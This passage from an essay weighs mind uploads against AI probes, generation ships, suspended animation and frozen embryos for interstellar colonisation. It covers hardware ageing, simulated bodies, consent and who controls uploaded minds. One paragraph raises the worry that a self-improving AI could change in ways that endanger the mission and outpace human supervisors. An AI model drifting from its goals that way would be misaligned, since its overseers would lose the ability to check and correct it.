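Ageing is a bigger worry on slower ships. Voyager 1 still works after nearly 50 years in space, but Bailer-Jones expects it to stop within a few years, and its computers are much simpler than an emulation's would be. Hein and Baxter propose keeping the main computer switched off between the stars, which may also reduce some kinds of radiation damage. They suggest that robots could replace failed modules from a store of spares, and that chips might one day repair themselves. As an illustration, if a tenth of the chips failed every decade, 63% would still work after 44 years,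 so the ship could carry extra. After 437 years only 1% would work, and the ship would need to make new ones.

### Why not send AI

A computer that could run an upload could also run an AI, which wouldn't require scanning anyone's brain. Hein and Baxter classified interstellar probes by their tasks. A probe that only explores could use AI designed for specific tasks. One that founds a colony would need a broad range of abilities at or above the human level, because large habitats go wrong in ways their designers can't foresee. Uploads would have human abilities, but artificial general intelligence would too, and most forecasts put it well before human emulation.

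An AI would probably also be lighter than an emulation. Hein and Baxter gave both the same mass because they assumed that a human-level AI would use as much computing as a simulated brain. But an AI would only have to do the same work, not reproduce the brain's synapses.

Prisco argued for human crews partly on the assumption that nobody would have such an AI, so a ship years from home would need human judgement aboard. That assumption now looks weak. Prisco's other answer is that most people will want human minds on the first journey. Wiley develops this point with two reasons why astronauts followed robotic probes to the Moon. People were more agile and better at making decisions on the spot, an advantage Wiley expects machines to erase. People also wanted to walk there themselves, a wish that uploads could fulfil but AI could not.

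Wanting to experience another star system firsthand is a good reason for someone to travel as an upload, provided that the upload is that person. It is a weaker reason for everyone else to pay for the trip, because an AI could send home the same pictures and measurements. It also does not require uploads to be on the first ship, because they could follow as signals once AI had built a receiver.

One argument for having people there from the start is that somebody should supervise the machines. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) raises the worry that an AI able to improve itself might change in ways that endanger the mission or its creators. Uploads would at least begin with human motives, but they might not keep them after centuries as software. A few uploads would also struggle to check the work of an AI that thought much faster.

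### Staying sane

No human mind has ever run as software, so nobody knows how one would cope. A commenter on Centauri Dreams' article about Tipler's proposal predicted that a brain without a body would go mad from something like phantom limb pain, which many amputees feel in the missing limb. Another replied that the upload would need a simulated body and surroundings. Neither had any evidence about uploads, but the worry is reasonable. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a quiet room with their sight, hearing and touch restricted. Most gave up within a few days, and some hallucinated.

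A simulated body would have to provide much more than sight and a pair of hands. The brain constantly receives signals about heartbeat, breathing, blood chemistry, posture, balance and digestion, and hormones reach it on a daily rhythm. If an accurate emulation of the brainstem received no signals from working lungs, it might well produce the feeling of suffocation. Only a few million fibres carry signals into the brain, so simulating their input would add little computing. It would be harder to know what signals to send, because many of the fibres in a scanned head would end where the neck was cut, and modellers would have to work out which of them had carried signals from the stomach, for example.

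An imitation body may not have to get every signal right. Cochlear implants replace some 30,000 nerve fibres from the inner ear with at most 22 electrodes, and many deaf people learn to understand speech through them. But that learning depends on the brain's plasticity, which the usual computing estimates for emulation leave out. Without plasticity, an upload could not adjust to a poor imitation of its body.

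Prisco thinks boredom and isolation would not be a problem, because a small ship could run hundreds or thousands of uploads who would keep one another company. By the earlier mass budget, running 200 at full speed would take 14 to 180 tonnes of equipment, which is much less than 200 living people would need but too much for a small ship. A probe of 70 to 900 kilograms could run only one mind at a time, and that person would be alone unless an AI kept them company. Passengers could avoid loneliness on the way by staying switched off, but after arrival the first to wake might face decades of building work, waiting years for Earth to answer each question.

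If an upload did break down, the ship's computer could restore it from an earlier saved state. Restoring it would be a powerful treatment, but it would erase everything the person had experienced since that state was saved. It would also make it easy to hide what had happened to them.

### Consent and control

Destructive scanning differs from other dangerous things adults can already agree to, including one-way expeditions, because the person dies at the first step, usually before anyone knows whether the copy will work. The upload would remember agreeing, but it would live with the result instead of the original person, and by then it might have no way to go home. Scanning people who have already died naturally would avoid killing anyone for the mission, but their brains would probably be in worse condition.

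Prisco considers the dispute about identity irrelevant here, writing that even if uploads were only copies, he would be "happy, but also grateful and honored" to have one take part in the first interstellar mission. Someone who feels this way doesn't need to settle whether they would survive uploading. The reply works best if the original stays alive, because with a destructive scan, a person who believes the upload is only a copy would be giving up their life to send someone else. It also leaves out the copy's own interests, and those who stay at home can't accept hardship on the copy's behalf.

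Prisco suggests that a cruder method, "sideloading", might be enough. The term, which comes from the novelist Greg Egan, means training a neural network on many harmless brain scans to imitate a living person. Nobody would have to die, but the result would be only a simulation of the person, like a digital twin.

Whoever controls an upload's computer can pause, copy, edit or delete the person inside. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, but an upload at Alpha Centauri would wait at least 8.8 years for a ruling. A living crew would be just as far from the police, but uploads would be more vulnerable because an attacker could torment one without leaving a mark, erase the memory and run the victim again. Designers could require several crew members to approve any change to a mind, and give each person a key to their own saved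 copies. Those protections would last only until someone found a flaw in the software, and the crew might have to run the ship with some members switched off.

In the worst case, the ship would work perfectly but no one aboard would be conscious. If emulations on ordinary chips feel nothing, the colonists would still send cheerful messages home, and nobody on Earth could tell that they felt nothing. This might not matter much for a scientific expedition, but if the purpose was to let people live on elsewhere, the mission would have failed completely. A civilisation that abandoned biological bodies in favour of uploads would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

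### Whether uploads would want to go

Roger Launius and Howard McCurdy, who have written widely on the history of spaceflight, point out that posthuman societies may not want to go to the stars. At home, uploads could live in any simulated landscape they liked, with their friends nearby and plenty of sunlight to power their computers. Interstellar delays would also feel longer to a fast mind. For an upload running at five times human speed, an 8.8-year wait for a reply from Alpha Centauri would feel like 44 years.

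Wiley answers that humanity must eventually spread beyond the solar system or go extinct. This is a reason to leave at some point, but the Sun will shine for billions of years, so it isn't much of a reason to hurry. A better reply is that a launch doesn't need the agreement of a whole society. If launches became cheap enough, a few enthusiasts could go while everyone else stayed.

Posthuman societies might also have their own reasons to travel. Robert Bradbury imagined civilisations turning the material around a star into nested shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Such computers work more efficiently in colder surroundings, so Bradbury and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that these civilisations might move to the outer edge of the galaxy. If so, they would not necessarily go to planets like Earth.

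### Sending living people instead

**Generation ships** are the heaviest option, but they carry their own habitat, so the passengers would not depend on machines building one before they arrived. No one has shown that a sealed ecosystem, or a society inside it, can last for centuries, and Wiley notes that studies of crews on long missions cover a few years at most. People born aboard would never have agreed to the voyage, and Wiley wonders how people would feel about spending their entire lives as an intermediate stage in somebody else's plan.

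**Suspended animation** would avoid that problem, since adults could choose to go and, if it worked, wake up as themselves. It would also remove the risk of conflict on the way. Wiley was confident that the technology would arrive early, partly because the first clinical trials had been approved in 2011. But those trials aimed to give surgeons a little more time to save badly injured patients, far short of 44 years. Radiation may be a deeper obstacle. A sleeper would receive perhaps 280 to 880 rad on the way, and about 400 rad at once kills roughly half of untreated people. People can survive more when the dose is spread over decades, because their cells repair some of the damage, but a body cold enough to stop ageing would probably stop repairing itself too.

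**Frozen embryos** weigh almost nothing, and a baby born in 2025 came from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years. Embryos would face the same radiation and could not repair the damage while frozen. Most of the mission's weight would be the artificial wombs, nurseries and habitats. No one has grown a human from embryo to birth outside a body, and Hein and Baxter note that the machines raising the children would need sophisticated social skills. The ethical problem is at least as serious as for generation ships, because the first children would grow up without human parents in an untested colony.

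| Option | Mass | Biggest unproven step | Main moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation ship | About 100 tonnes a person, perhaps more | A closed society lasting centuries | Descendants never chose the voyage |
| Suspended animation | Less than an awake crew; no firm estimate | Reviving a person after decades | Volunteers may never wake |
| Frozen embryos | Grams, plus wombs, nurseries and machines | Birth and upbringing without people | Children become part of an experiment |
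| Uploads | 70 kilograms to 260 tonnes for each running mind | Emulating a human brain | The scan kills, and the copy may feel nothing |

Uploads could act as parents to children grown from embryos, which would answer part of the objection to having machines raise them. Hein and Baxter also suggest sending genetic information by signal. Machines at the destination would print the DNA and insert it into stem cells that had travelled with them, so radiation could not damage the DNA on the way. Today's DNA printers are extremely inefficient, but a human genome is only about six billion bits, which would take about nine months to send at Parkin's rate of 260 bits a second. The smallest running emulation would take 1.2 million years.
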